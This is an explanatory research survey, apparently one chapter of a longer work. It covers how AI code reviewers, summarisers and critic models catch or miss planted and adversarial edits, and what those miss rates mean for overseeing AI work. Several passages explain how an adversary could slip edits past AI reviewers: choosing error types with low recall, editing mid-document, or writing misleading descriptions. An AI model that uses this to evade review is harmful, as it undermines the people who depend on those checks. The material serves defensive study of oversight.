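Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.6 came partly from making nearly three times as many comments. When only the first comment counts, its lead shrinks from 24 points to 6 (42 percent versus 36 percent). CRBugBench does not measure how many of the other comments were correct, so it can't show how much extra reading the higher recall requires.

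The number of comments probably doesn't fully explain the differences in recall between models. When the researchers asked Opus 4.8 for a more comprehensive list, it made 4.7 comments per review instead of 2.8, and its recall rose from 58 to 64 percent. That is still well below the recall of Opus 5, which gained almost nothing from the same request. For GPT-5.6 Sol, asking for a comprehensive list worked about as well as combining five separate reviews. On the bugs caught before merging, the request raised recall to 71.3 percent and cost $1.36 per task, while the combined reviews reached 70.4 percent and cost $8.07.

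Security reviews improved as well. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL, nearly all of them by accident. For most of the changes, they confirmed that the change caused the flaw by running an attack that had to fail before the change, succeed after it, and fail again once the flaw was fixed. With the same tools and reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8 percent of the flaws and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, found 76.2 percent. GPT-6 Sol found all but four of the flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, plus 58 others.

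Reviewers without tools did much worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave models only a pull request's diff and tested whether they could find one known bug in each of 174 cases. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. These models are older and the bugs are different, so the lack of tools explains only part of the gap. The commercial product Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent, although the judges rated 78 percent of its comments as useful. A team that judged the product by the quality of its comments would not notice how many bugs it missed.

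### What the figures leave out

By design, human reviewers caught half of the public bugs in CRBugBench before merging. Opus 5 caught 64.2 percent of the half that they missed, so together they would have caught

50% + 50% × 0.642 = 82.1%.

The real detection rate is probably lower, because the benchmark cannot include bugs that nobody has found yet. Those bugs are likely to be harder to find than average, and they are the kind an adversary wants to introduce.

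Recall was up to 25.5 percent lower on the company's code than on the public projects. One reason is that only 22.8 percent of the company's bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1 percent in the public projects, but this accounts for only a fifth of the gap. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that private code also requires specialised knowledge that models never learned. Models may also have seen some of the public projects and their later fixes during training, which would inflate the public scores. The security study found only weak evidence of this. Four of the five models that could be tested did slightly worse on flaws fixed after their training ended, but none of the differences was statistically clear.

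### Large changes and distant causes

To find out what makes a bug hard to catch, Yang, He and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It expresses effects as changes in the odds,

odds = p / (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the agent catches the bug. If a bug was visible in the diff, the odds were 2.6 times as high. An agent that catches 50 percent of the bugs that are not visible there would therefore catch about 72 percent of otherwise similar bugs that are.

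Agents were less likely to catch bugs in larger changes. An increase of one standard deviation in the size of a change (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of detection by 0.59, which would reduce a 50 percent detection rate to 37 percent. Agents also missed more bugs in pull requests that mixed source code with tests and configuration files, and in pull requests meant to fix another bug. The researchers suspect that when an agent reviews a bug fix, it concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it might break.

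Repository size had no significant effect after controlling for the size of the change. This fits evidence from financial reports, where the amount of material to check seemed to matter more than length itself. It also suggests that splitting a large change into smaller pull requests would help the reviewer.

A much smaller comparison seems to show an even steeper decline. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) gave five mid-size or cheaper models only the diff. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.847 on planted bugs, where the median diff was five lines, and 0.066 on real pull requests, where it was 117 lines. However, a program made the answer key for the real pull requests by marking every passage changed in a bug fix as the location of a bug, so the low score may be due as much to errors in the key as to the model's mistakes. On another set of 50 real pull requests,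 with a key written by people, the same model scored 0.364. This is still less than half its score on the planted bugs, so short planted examples are a poor guide to performance on real changes.

### Finding the right file but missing the bug

When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file. Across the six strongest models in CRBugBench, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of cases and commented on it in 80.2 percent, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. Opus 5 commented on the faulty file in 91.9 percent of cases and correctly identified the bug in 75 percent.

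The security study had a similar result. In 68 percent of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. In one case, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, allowed the program to keep using memory it had already released. All eight models commented on the file, but four reported the opposite problem, that the program never released the memory. A developer who acted on that report might fix the wrong thing, although the report at least gives a careful developer a reason to look at the right file.

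The three best models together found about nine in ten of the security flaws, and adding the other five raised the total only to 242 out of 265. All eight missed the remaining 23, many more than one would expect if their errors were independent. An adversary who found a kind of flaw that all eight miss would not need to know which of them was reviewing the code.

Some agents trusted the pull request's description of the code. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the developer had described the intended behaviour in both the pull request and a code comment, but the code did something else. Every model approved the faulty condition. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it. These examples come from a close reading of only 20 tasks, so they do not show how often this happens. They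 are still worrying, because an adversary who submits a change also writes its description. One possible precaution is to have the agent work out what the code does before it sees the description, and then compare the two.

Running the code is another way to check a description, but agents rarely did it. They spent about 75 percent of their steps reading and searching and 8 percent running anything. Opus 5 ran code more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and this exposed a few bugs that other models missed. In one task, it installed development tools and built a small test to prove that a file was missing from the finished program.

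### Deliberate tampering

The bugs in these benchmarks were mistakes, not deliberate attempts to get a harmful change approved. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) found that model reviewers detected 50 to 60 percent of malicious changes when reviewing one pull request at a time, but only 16 to 22 percent when reviewing a window of 24 at once.

People who install software face a harder version of this problem, because each new release bundles many changes together and two releases of a large program can differ by millions of lines. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents LILY, a tool that looks for backdoors, hidden functions that give access to anyone who knows the secret trigger. LILY runs the old and new versions of a program and compares what they do. It is not a language model and does not read the code. The nightly check that exposed the 2003 Linux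 backdoor compared the contents of files instead.

LILY relies on fuzzing, which automatically tests a program by running it on a very large number of varied inputs. For each input, LILY records which types of system call the program makes. A system call is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. A useful backdoor needs system calls because a program cannot affect anything outside itself without them.

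Let S_new(x) be the set of system calls that the new version makes on input x, and S_old(x) the set that the old version makes. LILY first runs the new version on inputs saved from earlier tests, to build a collection N of its normal sets. It then tries new inputs for ten minutes and raises an alarm if

S_new(x) is not in N, and S_new(x) ≠ S_old(x).

The first condition excludes ordinary new features, as long as the saved inputs already trigger them. The second excludes unusual behaviour that the old version shared. LILY then traces the suspicious calls back to the changed lines that caused them.

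In 2011, attackers replaced the official release of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, with one containing a backdoor. Anyone who logged in with a username that included ":)" gained full control of the machine. When LILY's fuzzer tries such a name, the backdoored version makes a combination of network and program-launching calls that it never makes on the saved inputs and that the old version does not make. LILY's report points to seven of the 1,407 lines that differ between the two releases.

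Kokkonis and colleagues tested LILY on 13 programs, using three real backdoors and ten they had made for an earlier benchmark. They ran each test 20 times because fuzzing is partly random. LILY detected the backdoor in 90 percent of the runs on single changes and 83 percent of the runs on whole releases, and it found every backdoor at least once. Its reports averaged no more than 12 lines for any program. For PHP, they averaged 11 lines, although the releases differed by an average of 2.1 million lines.

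The researchers also ran LILY on 432 harmless changes and 50 harmless releases. The table shows how often it raised a false alarm, and how often it would have done so with only one of its two conditions.

| Condition for an alarm | Single changes | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| Different from the old version | 10% | 58% |
| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent produces more false alarms than real ones if attacks are rare. If one change in 10,000 contained a backdoor, LILY would catch it nine times in ten but would also raise about 20 false alarms. A maintainer who had to read a dozen lines for each alarm would read about 250 lines in total, which is little work for catching a backdoor.

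LILY needs an earlier version of the program that is free of the backdoor, and it can detect only behaviour that the fuzzer triggers. In a sample of 337 changes, the ten-minute tests covered about 32 percent of the code on average, mainly because some projects let the fuzzer reach only part of the program. An adversary could try to corrupt the saved inputs that define normal behaviour. In a simulation of this attack, detection fell to about half. A stricter mode restored detection, but false alarms rose to about 3 percent for single changes and 18 percent for releases.

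LILY would probably also miss the switch from dollars to cents in the ordering program, because the program would print the wrong amounts but make the same system calls. Catching an edit like that still requires a reviewer that understands what the code is for. The two methods complement each other, and a language model could also examine the few lines that LILY reports.

### How AI reviews affect human reviewers

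Most projects that use a reviewing agent still have a person approve the change, so it matters how the agent's comments affect that person's review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote these complete reviews themselves but presented them as automatic.

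Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for those who started without one, but the extra problems were mostly minor. Both groups found a median of 50 percent of the planted problems, which two independent developers had rated as more severe than the others. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted problems on average, so the developers who read them first added very few. One serious bug that GPT-4 missed was a single wrong number that made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal.

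The AI reviews seem to have drawn developers' attention to the lines GPT-4 flagged. Developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371. The AI reviews did not save time. Reviews took an average of 56 minutes with GPT-4's comments and 42 minutes without them, though this difference was not statistically significant. Developers were about equally confident in both cases.

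When the starting review listed every planted problem, developers usually kept them all in the review. A better AI reviewer should therefore raise detection, and current models are far better than GPT-4. The study was small, and its programs had at most 528 lines. But even with a better reviewer, if people look mainly at the code its review covers, they will tend to miss whatever the review misses, and an adversary would want to put edits there.

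This also affects the estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs in CRBugBench. The human reviewers in that calculation wrote their comments without seeing the agent's review. If they had read it first, they might have missed some of the bugs they caught.

In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46 percent of developers said they often worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. Respondents had found helpful ways to deal with other serious problems, such as imprecise comments, but not with this one. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the model's. This would keep the two reviews independent, but it would not save any time, and the experiment did not test it.

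## Summaries: whether a changed clause reaches the reader

Someone who reads only a summary can't see what the model left out, so they depend on the model even more than a developer who starts from a model's code review but still has the code on the screen.

In an invented example, a shopkeeper agrees to a five-year lease that the landlord can end early with six months' notice. Before the signing, someone changes "six months" to "six weeks" on page 20 of the 40-page document. The shopkeeper asks a model for a one-page summary, and the model can fail to alert the shopkeeper to the change in three ways.

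Suppose an edit changes the notice period in a shopkeeper's lease from six months to six weeks. A model summarizing the lease may itself leave out the notice period and describe only the rent, repairs and insurance. It may instead write "six months" because similar periods are common in leases. This is worse than leaving the period out, because the summary then matches what the shopkeeper remembers agreeing to. Or the model may correctly write "six weeks" without remarking on it. That still helps a shopkeeper who remembers the deal, since a wrong figure is easier to spot on one page than among 40, but it won't help a business partner who never knew the agreed period.

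A reviewer only has to report the changed clause. A summariser has to judge the clause important enough to include and then state it correctly, and the reader has to recognise that it is wrong. Suppose that a model mentions the notice period in 60 percent of its summaries and gets it right in 90 percent of those, and that readers recognise the error half the time. The edit then comes to light in

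0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 27%

of cases. A one-page summary also has room for about a fortieth of the lease, so most clauses have to go, and a missing one doesn't look like a mistake. Like the nodule work-up in the radiology experiment, a request for a summary can lead a model to leave out something it would have reported if asked openly.

### Edited radiology reports

*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether small edits reach the reader. It used the conclusions of 300 CT and MRI reports. A program replaced one to 16 medical terms in some copies, using a dictionary that a radiologist had checked, and deleted findings from others. Six models then wrote summaries for patients from the original and edited versions, in separate requests, which gave 18,000 pairs to compare. The table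 shows how often the two best models failed to pass on a replaced term.

| Type of term | Example of an edit | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | One body part for another | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty | "No evidence" becomes "cannot exclude" | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Description | "Mild" becomes "marked" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease | "Adenoma" becomes "adenocarcinoma" | 8.1% | 11.7% |

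Changes of disease appeared in the summaries most reliably, presumably because the disease is a summary's main subject. An adversary who wanted to hide an edit from the summary's reader would do better to change a finding's severity or certainty. In one report, the edit changed the swelling of some lymph nodes from "mild" to "marked", but Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary mentioned only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung". That phrase is true of both versions, so a patient could not tell from it that the finding had become more serious.

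The length of the texts cannot explain these losses, because the conclusions in the three collections averaged 64 to 149 words. A model that omits one detail in five from a single paragraph will probably omit more from a 40-page lease.

GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected deletions in 87 to 90 percent of cases, compared with about 40 percent for replaced terms. A summary reflects a deletion by leaving out the deleted finding. This is the right behaviour for a summariser that has only the edited text, but it also means that the edit succeeded and the patient never hears about the finding.

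The miss rates in the table may be somewhat too high. GPT-5 listed the differences between each pair of summaries, and the scoring counted an edit as missed if it was not on the list, so some of the misses may be GPT-5's rather than the summarisers'. The count also combines omission with smoothing, and the scoring did not record whether any model remarked that an edited finding looked odd. Both summarisers date from 2025, and newer models may keep more detail.

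### Dropped caveats

There seems to be no comparable experiment on long contracts or financial reports, but several studies measure what models leave out when they summarize unaltered documents. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these omissions change a reader's decision. It used the management's discussion from 300 quarterly reports and the transcripts of 297 calls between executives and analysts. Models condensed these texts to about 4 percent of their length. Two other models read the originals and the summaries and judged whether the outlook for the company's shares was bad, neutral or good.

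When models read summaries by GPT-5.4 mini instead of the originals, their judgement changed for 31.5 percent of the reports and 24.9 percent of the calls. When they reread the originals, it changed for 7.0 and 5.7 percent. Summaries of up to 40 bullet points still changed the judgement more often than rereading did. These figures may differ for human analysts.

The summaries mostly kept the headline results and dropped the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. This context made up 25 percent of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9 percent of the facts in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context to summaries that had changed the judgement, 37 percent of the judgements changed back. Adding the same number of other facts from the same report reversed only 16 to 19 percent, so the missing context was an important cause but not the only one.

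Summaries of research also omit the limits of findings. A trial's finding that a drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60 may become a claim that the drug lowers blood pressure. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made broader claims than the originals in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although all ten are old by late 2026.

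When a model simplifies a consumer contract, its omissions can all favour the company. Arbel (2024), in *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, had GPT-4 simplify clauses from well-known companies' terms. Netflix's terms made payments non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law", but GPT-4 wrote that Netflix could not give refunds at all. It also simplified an arbitration clause from the *Wall Street Journal* and left out the exception that let customers complain to government agencies.

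One reason may be that what models treat as important matches human judgement only weakly, a finding Lee and colleagues cite from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025). Models also lose track of who made a claim. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) reports that they did this more often when summarising real events than when retelling them as stories. A summary of a lease could turn "the landlord states that the roof is sound" into "the roof is sound".

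### Usual terms in place of the real ones

Models can usually find a clause in a contract when someone asks for it by name. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often they wrongly answered that a contract had no relevant clause. The rate was 1.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 percent for GPT-4.1, though one small open model exceeded 30 percent.

Stating a clause correctly is harder than finding it. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) asked four models to extract 41 types of clause from the contracts in CUAD. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the extracts with passages that legal experts had marked. Among the clauses the models found, Gemini rejected 67 to 74 percent of those about amounts and 29 to 35 percent of those about dates and periods, such as the notice period in the lease.

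These rates are probably too high, because the judge had to reject any extract that lacked even one exception, and no person checked its verdicts. The differences between models are more informative. Of GPT-5.2's rejected extracts, 21 percent added a condition and about 5 percent dropped one (the second figure is calculated from the published scores). Of Qwen3-32B's, about 3.5 percent added a condition and 24 percent dropped one. The shopkeeper could check the lease and see that an added condition isn't there, but nothing in the summary would prompt them to look for a dropped one.

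Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect that models replace unusual amounts with common ones, such as the $5 million or $10 million often used for liability caps. This would be smoothing, but they did not alter any contracts to check. Researchers could test for it by giving a model two copies of a lease, one with six months' notice and one with six weeks', and seeing whether its errors on the second copy tend towards six months.

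There is some evidence that models can summarise famous books from memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote with and without the text of 25 books. A model judge generally preferred the summaries based on the text, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, it often preferred those written from memory. If someone had altered the copy of *Hamlet*, a summary from memory would describe the play as Shakespeare wrote it. A model could make the same mistake with a standard-form lease, because it has seen many similar ones in training.

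### Long documents and the position of the edit

Two 2024 benchmarks extended the study of summaries to very long texts. *FABLES* examined summaries of whole books, including what they left out. Between a third and two-thirds of the summaries omitted key events, according to *The summary that ate the caveat*, an online guide. *Summary of a Haystack* combined summarising with the needle-in-a-haystack test, using sets of 100 documents that total about 88,000 words.

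In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) used those sets and five others to test whether a passage's position affects how accurately models summarize it. They split each text into its documents or sections and had a small checking model compare every sentence of the summary with each part. Summaries tended to be less accurate about the middle than about the beginning and end. They also became less accurate when the researchers moved the most important documents to the middle.

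Accuracy fell as the input grew, then rose again beyond a certain length as the models concentrated on the end. This suggests that page 20 of 40 is a good place for an adversary to edit the lease. But the test used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may not have the same weakness. It also measured whether the statements in a summary were correct, after adjusting for how much of each part the summary covered, so it does not show how often a summary would omit a clause from the middle entirely.

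The models that check summaries have a position bias too. When Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the checker and reordered the documents, its accuracy changed by up to 7.8 points. They therefore recommend checking a summary against one document at a time.

### Finding what a summary leaves out

A second model could compare the summary with the full document, but it would probably miss omissions, as the judges of clinical notes did. Fox and colleagues found that more reasoning made those judges better overall, but they still did worse on omissions than on other errors. In a case from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark on Korean court rulings, a small model accepted a summary that gave the right outcome but left out an essential part of the Supreme Court's reasoning.

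Specialised tools do better. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) trained a program on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The program learned which sentences in a patient's record clinicians tend to include, and it lists any that a model's summary leaves out. Across 25 hospital admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians considered meaningful. The true number may be higher, because the clinicians judged only the omissions the program listed.

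These lists take time to read. *CARE* (2026), another tool for medical summaries, recovered 89 to 92 percent of known omissions, but on two collections it did so by showing the reader 26 and 29 percent of the original sentences. The same share of the lease would be more than ten pages. A tool that learns what people usually include in summaries could also miss an unusual clause that an adversary added, because few past summaries would mention anything like it.

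*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes a way to check whether a summary includes one particular fact. The method changes that fact in the source, for example from six weeks to nine, and leaves the summary alone. If S is the summary, X the source and X′ the changed source, a simple version of the measure is

ln p(S | X) − ln p(S | X′),

where p is the probability that a model gives to the summary's words after reading the source. If the summary says "six weeks", it becomes much less probable after the change, and the difference is large. If it does not mention the notice period, the probability should stay about the same. The method leaves the choice of facts to the user, so the shopkeeper would already have to suspect the notice clause.

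### Asking for exceptions and quotations

Asking a model to be accurate or complete has done little to improve summaries. Paschali and colleagues tested a one-sentence request and a prompt that warned the models they would be evaluated on completeness and accuracy. On average, the models passed on replaced terms slightly less well with the warning. The prompt with the warning also asked them to avoid needlessly alarming language, which may have encouraged them to tone down severe findings. *The summary that ate the caveat* reports that asking for accuracy roughly doubled overgeneralisation in the experiment by Peters and Chin-Yee.

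Telling the model what to keep works better. When Lee and colleagues asked for the caveat, comparison or qualifier that belongs with each important point, changed judgements fell from 31.5 to 21.2 percent for quarterly reports. For the calls, where ordinary summaries had already kept most of the context, the fall from 24.9 to 22.1 percent was too small to be statistically clear. In tests by Wan and colleagues, telling models to focus on a particular part of the text was moderately effective, but summarising the parts separately and merging the results made summaries less accurate. Similarly, model reviewers of scientific papers usually found more errors when the instructions named the kinds to look for.

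Exact quotations help expose errors that a paraphrase can hide. *Gavel* (2026), which evaluates summaries of long legal cases, uses a checklist of items and requires the model to copy the supporting text word for word. If the shopkeeper asks the model to quote the notice clause, an omission becomes obvious, and searching the lease for the quotation would reveal whether the model had changed "six weeks" back to "six months". *The summary that ate the caveat* suggests having the model quote every exception, condition and figure first, then write the summary and mark which items it dropped, but reports no test of this prompt.

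Even when asked for quotations, a model can quote "six weeks" without comment. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) recorded 12 cases in which a model answering questions about privacy policies uncritically repeated the companies' euphemisms. Asking which terms are unusual for that kind of document might help, but none of these studies tried it. Researchers could test it by requesting ordinary summaries, summaries with quotations and lists of unusual terms for the same altered leases, then counting how often the model omits, smooths, repeats or flags the changed period in each format. They would also need unaltered leases to count how many ordinary terms the model calls unusual.

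## What these miss rates mean for overseeing AI work

The experiments so far measured how often a reviewer finds an error that is known to be there. Someone who supervises thousands of AI-written contracts, reports or code changes also needs to know whether more reviewers would help, how many reports people will have to check, and how much protection is left when an adversary chooses the edit. The published detection rates are enough to answer these questions roughly.

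### Adding more reviewers

The eleven AI systems that Litvak tested on psychology papers found 71, 66, 60, 60, 59, 57, 56, 52, 42, 36 and 30 of the 100 planted errors. If the misses were independent, knowing that one system had missed an error would tell us nothing about whether the others would miss it too. The chance that all eleven missed a given error would then be the product of their miss rates:

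0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015.

On average, 0.015 of the 100 errors would get past every system, or about one error in every 65 repetitions of the experiment. In the actual experiment, seven did.

Part of the gap comes from counting closely related systems separately. The eleven include three Claude models and two settings each of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If the best system from each of the five suppliers missed errors independently, about two errors would get past all five, still well short of seven.

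Misses are correlated when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. This can happen because some errors are harder than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 30 percent overall, so if their misses were independent, 9 percent of errors would get past both. The actual figure is 13 percent, because both reviewers often miss the same hard errors. With ten such reviewers, about 80 times as many errors get past all of them as would if their misses were independent. The seven errors that all of Litvak's systems missed were omissions, which are hard for every reviewer.

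Models also share misconceptions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli expresses this overlap as an effective number of independent votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

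where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Difficulty, measured by how much 100 people disagreed about an item, explained only about 7 percent of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. However, the "correct" answer was whichever one most of the 100 people chose, and a third of the items were those that divided people most, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, in which ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

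Both studies combined models by majority vote, which would be a mistake for reviewers because the vote would miss an edit that only one reviewer in eleven finds. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Nobody can pick out the one correct exam answer without already knowing it, but a person can look up the passage that a reviewer's report names, so it makes sense to keep every report.

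In Litvak's experiment, the best system found 71 errors, and pooling the reports from all eleven systems found 22 more. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments in total, compared with 512 from the best one, which is about 140 extra comments for each extra error before removing duplicates.

### Searching for rare edits

Experimenters usually put at least one error into every document they test. Real tampering is presumably much rarer. Suppose someone has altered one document in 1,000, and the reviewer performs as GPT-5 did on the financial documents of Lovering and colleagues, with a recall of 64 percent and 2.6 other reports per document. If m is the number of reports per document, p the share of documents with an edit and R the recall, the number of reports for each edit found is

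m / (p × R) = 2.6 / (0.001 × 0.64) ≈ 4,060.

Based on the experts' grading of GPT-5's reports, about 2,100 of these would identify real inconsistencies that nobody had planted. Those are worth correcting, but they also make the tampering harder to recognize. A liability cap that someone lowered on purpose looks exactly like a typing error, so a person would have to find out how each wrong figure got into the text.

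If each report took five minutes to check, a person would need about 340 hours to find one edit. Finding that edit means reviewing about 1,560 documents, which average 63,000 tokens. Reading them all at the normal pace in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues would take a person between 3,700 and 7,400 hours, and the person would miss some edits too. For edits that create a contradiction, the language model reviewer therefore cuts the work by a factor of 11 to 22.

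A clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. If the reviewer finds no edit in a document, the chance that the document contains one falls only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,800.

### When an adversary chooses the edit

An average detection rate depends on the mix of errors in the test. If wᵢ is the share of errors of type i and Rᵢ is the reviewer's recall on that type, the average is

R = Σ wᵢRᵢ.

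An adversary who knows the reviewer's weaknesses can use only the type of edit with the lowest recall. The table shows how this would affect three of the reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested on astrophysics papers, all with detailed instructions.

| Error type | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80% | 91% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 71% | 74% |
| General | 73% | 56% | 82% |
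| Citations | 18% | 27% | 47% |
| All types | 61% | 61% | 71% |

GPT-5.5 misses 39 percent of all errors but 82 percent of citation errors. It performs as well as Claude Code overall, but an adversary could get errors past it more easily. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Skepthical raises the average detection rate by only 9 points but the lowest category rate by almost 29. For a buyer worried about tampering, the lowest rates are therefore the more useful comparison, though each is based on only about 45 errors and needs some caution. A test with finer categories would probably reveal even weaker spots.

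The more errors an adversary plants, the more likely a reviewer is to catch at least one. If someone plants citation errors in five papers and GPT-5.5 catches each with a probability of 18 percent, the chance that all five go unnoticed is 0.82⁵, or 37 percent. One discovery may be enough to make people recheck everything from the same author. A single edit, like the one that lowered the cap in the supply agreement, is harder to guard against.

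### Critic models

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This goes wrong when the raters overlook mistakes. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, therefore trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that points out mistakes in code to the raters.

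To make training examples for CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and were asked to confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. This check made the bugs more like adversarial edits than most planted errors are. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and training rewarded CriticGPT for writing the kind they preferred.

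Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. For naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT found about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

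McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic objected to an answer, a second person agreed in 24 percent of cases that it had found a serious problem. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 percent of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the first contains only answers the critic had faulted. But an overseer needs a critic in large part to choose which answers deserve a second look.

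The experiment provides little evidence about finding one bad line in a long text, since the answers averaged only 300 to 400 tokens, about a page. Training on inserted bugs also led CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs, and an adversary would look for those kinds.

OpenAI later built a reviewer that can search a whole code repository and run the program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says that CriticGPT had not been suitable for practical use. By October 2025, the new reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments.

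To keep programmers from ignoring the reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want it to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

This is sensible for everyday bugs, but the right threshold depends on the stakes. In the supply agreement, the lowered cap costs the manufacturer $3.5 million if a bad batch of pumps causes $4 million of damage. A report with a 1 percent chance of exposing that edit would be worth $35,000, far more than a lawyer would charge to check two clauses. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs might never make such a report. Trębacz and colleagues let users adjust the balance through instructions, so someone worried about tampering can ask for doubtful cases too.

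### Dividing a long text

Another approach is to split the work into pieces small enough to check. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise books in stages. The model summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. A person could check any step without reading the whole book.

This helps with an error that is visible within one piece, such as a column with the wrong total, but a contradiction between distant pieces can get lost. Suppose a model divides the 60-page supply agreement into ten parts of six pages. The altered cap is in one part, and the insurance schedule with the old figure is in another. A reader of the summaries can compare the two figures only if the summaries of both parts keep them. If each summary keeps such a figure 60 percent of the time, both figures survive one stage of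 summarizing in 36 percent of cases and two stages in 13 percent. A person who checked each summary against its source might find nothing false, even if the contradiction had been lost.

A reviewer could instead compare the parts in pairs. Ten parts make 45 pairs of 12 pages each, or 540 pages. That is nine times the length of the agreement and about 216,000 tokens, which is still manageable for a model. But the number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the document's length. A 600-page report has 100 such parts and 4,950 pairs, so the model would have to read about 24 million tokens.

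A reviewer could use less compute by carrying a list of figures, definitions and promises from one part of the document to the next, much like the running summary that helped OpenAIReview find errors in scientific papers. The list helps only if it includes the details an edit affects, and an adversary would prefer to change something that looks too minor to record.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer or a piece of work is correct, and a judge, usually a person, decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when they had tried it only on simple images. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge may be able to settle questions too hard to investigate alone.

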